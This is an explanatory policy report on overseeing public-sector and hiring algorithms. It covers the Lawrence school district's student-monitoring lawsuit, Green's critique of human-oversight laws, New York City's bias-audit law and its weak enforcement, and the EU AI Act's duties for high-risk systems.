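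Contracts also determine who can call the police. Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warns that districts which don't read their contracts closely may be authorising a company to hand student data to the police on their behalf. Durham's agreement barred Gaggle from selling students' data and required it to return the data to the district when the agreement ended. The expiry date also forced the board to decide whether to renew. Lawrence's board could reconsider its contract every year, while a three-year contract like Vancouver's offers that chance less often.

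In autumn 2025, the Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote or a public announcement, as Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) and The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* report. Nine current and former students had already sued, alleging unconstitutional searches and violations of press freedom and asking for an emergency order, according to the US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025). The public learned of the switch when the district's lawyers cited it in arguing for the case to be dismissed.

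Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026 because the district had changed vendors but was otherwise doing the same thing. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026), she dismissed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring, which no longer affected them. The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue.

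Student journalists had also asked for the contracts, costs and internal messages behind the switch. The district quoted them almost $13,000 and produced nothing for months. Vratil found that it had not acted in good faith, and in July she ordered it to pay $113,480 in legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026). The district also has to hand over the documents.

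The trial is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). One dispute is whether the district kept its promise to exempt student journalists from Gaggle. EFF reported in 2024 that the district had removed the software from their devices, but the students allege that it never honoured the exemption. Editors could have checked at the time by typing a phrase that normally set off an alert, but administrators had told them to stop testing.

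## Laws that require human oversight or published bias audits

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had no audit of its monitoring software to give its board. Some legislators have tried to guarantee overseers more. Many laws and policies let a public body use an algorithm only if a person supervises the algorithm's decisions, and New York City requires employers that use hiring software to publish a bias audit. The European Union's AI Act combines human oversight with monitoring, impact assessments and explanations.

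### The case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that describe how people should supervise algorithms in government. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score, and treats supervision by councils and the public separately.

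| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law | Almost any human involvement gets round it |
| Stresses that staff keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's documents on its child welfare score | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful" |

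He first argues that a restriction on "solely" automated decisions does not cover the most disputed systems, those in child welfare and criminal justice, because a person usually makes the final decision there already. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". Twelve of the laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision, but people have to know about that right, and the decision may already have harmed them by the time they use it.

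Green then argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites the experiments in which explanations and visible formulas did not help people spot a model's mistakes, and older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. He argues that such results are likely, since an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to judge each prediction, which is harder than making one.

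A rule that relies on people to catch an algorithm's errors makes a bad tool look safe if they cannot catch them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's errors, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify the change if it does.

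Requiring human oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work". By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to use such a system.

### Workers who do correct errors

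Green's claim about what people can do is too broad. He briefly mentions that Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many wrong scores. Staff in Los Angeles also noticed when their model marked a worrying report as low-risk. The job centre counsellors fit his account better, since those who saw the model's reasons became less accurate, partly because they rejected correct ratings.

The difference may be that staff in both counties could read about the case itself, while a counsellor judging whether somebody will still be unemployed in a year has no record to check. People seem to correct an algorithm when they can see facts it lacked or misread, and to do badly when they have to predict better than it does. A law that simply requires human oversight does not distinguish between these situations.

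Most of Green's conclusion still holds given this evidence. Allegheny's staff may have corrected many individual cases, but the software stayed broken for more than two years. Counting how often staff disagree with an algorithm would not help much either. In their guidance, European and British data protection authorities treat near-constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the decisions, but staff would also nearly always agree with a very good algorithm.

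### Evidence before adoption

Green doesn't want to take people out of the decisions. He wants agencies to justify any high-stakes algorithm in writing before they adopt it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For the others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous, public tests support the algorithm:

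| | Well-tested, open algorithm | Poorly tested or secret algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision follows fixed rules | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |
| Decision needs individual judgement | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | Only people decide |

The agency would have to test how people and an algorithm work together before using them together. Developers would first test the algorithm with volunteers and fix any problems, then repeat the test with the staff who would use it. None of the 41 policies required such a test before launch. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance to see whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

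The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology. Another is the US procedure in which agencies publish a draft rule and respond to comments. Arkansas had not followed this procedure properly for its care formula.

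Amsterdam's experience supports the demand for tests, because its trial on real applications exposed problems that its completed assessments had missed. But no experiment with volunteers would have revealed Allegheny's wrong zeros, so monitoring after launch matters as much as the report before it. Public approval can also mean little, as when Lawrence's school board first approved Gaggle without discussion. A council could do the same with a long report that omits the expected hit rate, and Green does not specify which figures the report must contain.

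### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on a published number. According to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), it was the first law of its kind in the United States. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies that use certain software to choose among candidates for jobs or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify the candidates. Most of these employers and agencies are private companies, but those meant to check them are non-specialists: job seekers, journalists and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

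The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. For software that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

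The same ratio can describe very different situations. Software that selects 4% of men and 3% of women also scores 0.75. Software that selects 98% of men and 96% of women scores 0.98, which looks nearly equal, even though it rejects women twice as often as men. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers, so a program that chose people at random would score close to 1.

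The ratios leave out anyone who did not state their sex or race, and the law does not cover age or disability. An auditor may also omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's numbers, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other employers that use the same software. Suppose two employers each consider 100 men and 100 women:

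| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 25 | 0.50 for women |
| Employer B | 30 | 55 | 0.55 for men |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Either employer could post the bottom row. A woman applying to Employer A would then read that the software treats men and women equally, even though it selects men twice as often there.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. They may omit some periods from the records if they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), and the rules don't settle how they get access to the software or what evidence they should collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise concerns about the impact ratio, the groups the law covers and the reliability of the data. Both work for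 Eticas.ai, which carries out such audits, so they have experience of the current rules and a commercial interest in better ones.

### Who posts an audit and who checks it

The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the software's score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% could conclude that it needs no audit. Employers can thus avoid the law by involving a human, as is also possible under the rules on "solely" automated decisions that Green criticises.

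For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be ignoring the law. Employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published ratios probably give too favourable a picture.

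The city agency could have found out more, because it can investigate employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the agency's system for enforcing the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several of them.

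The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging such cases and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither in its review. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Assessing some of these takes expertise, but an official with no statistical training can check whether an auditor has ties to the employer or whether the summary is online.

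The agency mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 information line with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency told the auditors it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but since most test complaints did not reach it, it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been common.

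According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Such violations remain the biggest gap, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that its audit was faulty.

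The agency may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and warns companies to expect tougher enforcement in general. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of public bodies

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies use to decide on welfare benefits, hire staff or police. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so the care formula in Arkansas and the Dutch welfare tool Avola would probably fall outside it.

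A developer may decide that its system is exempt, for instance because it only prepares work for a person, but not if the system profiles people. Unlike an employer in New York, the developer must register this decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months, days before they were due to start. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first relevant standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers keep up to date. As of December 2026 the dates are:

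| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Human oversight, monitoring and impact assessments for high-risk systems in areas such as welfare and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public bodies' systems that were already in use by then, unless someone changes the design significantly | 2 August 2030 |

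A city that launches a fraud model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

The Act requires a public body to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This answers part of Green's criticism, but the Act does not require anyone to test whether the overseers catch mistakes, and training certificates don't show whether they do. A council could ask the agency to have staff review 50 old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and to report how many of the wrong scores the staff rejected.

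The duty to monitor is the most likely to produce evidence a lay body can use. The developer's instructions must state how accurate the system is, and the public body must monitor the system according to those instructions, report problems and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. A council could then compare the system's measured accuracy with the accuracy the developer stated.

How much the instructions help a council depends on which figures they include. If a developer states only overall accuracy, a council may miss even a complete failure, as in the invented welfare office. The developer must also have its own plan for monitoring the system in use, and the European Commission must publish a template for such plans by 2 September 2027. If the template requires hit rates and false alarms for different groups, councils could get the figures that Rotterdam never reported.

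Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess the system's impact on people's fundamental rights. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must send the result to the regulator and publish a summary in an EU database.

An agency can write all of this before the system scores anyone, so the document would look much the same for a good model and a bad one. The 2026 changes let agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments and promise them a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool to fill it in. These changes save time but make it easier to complete the form without thinking. The list of affected groups can still help a council later. If an assessment names parents, for example, the council can ask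 how many false alarms involved parents, a group that Amsterdam's bias test left out.

The regulation also lets public bodies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to look for bias when other data is not enough and strict safeguards are in place. But this provision "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection", so a council that wants the test has to ask for it.

People seriously affected by a decision can ask the public body to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not postpone this right, but the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The explanation could reveal an error in someone's record, but not a bias against a whole group.

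Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system from the regulator, which must provide it "in accessible language". If the documents do not settle whether the system discriminates, these bodies can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. This could give an equality authority with no programmers the kind of analysis that Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. Each country decides which bodies have these powers, and a city council or local audit office may not be among them.
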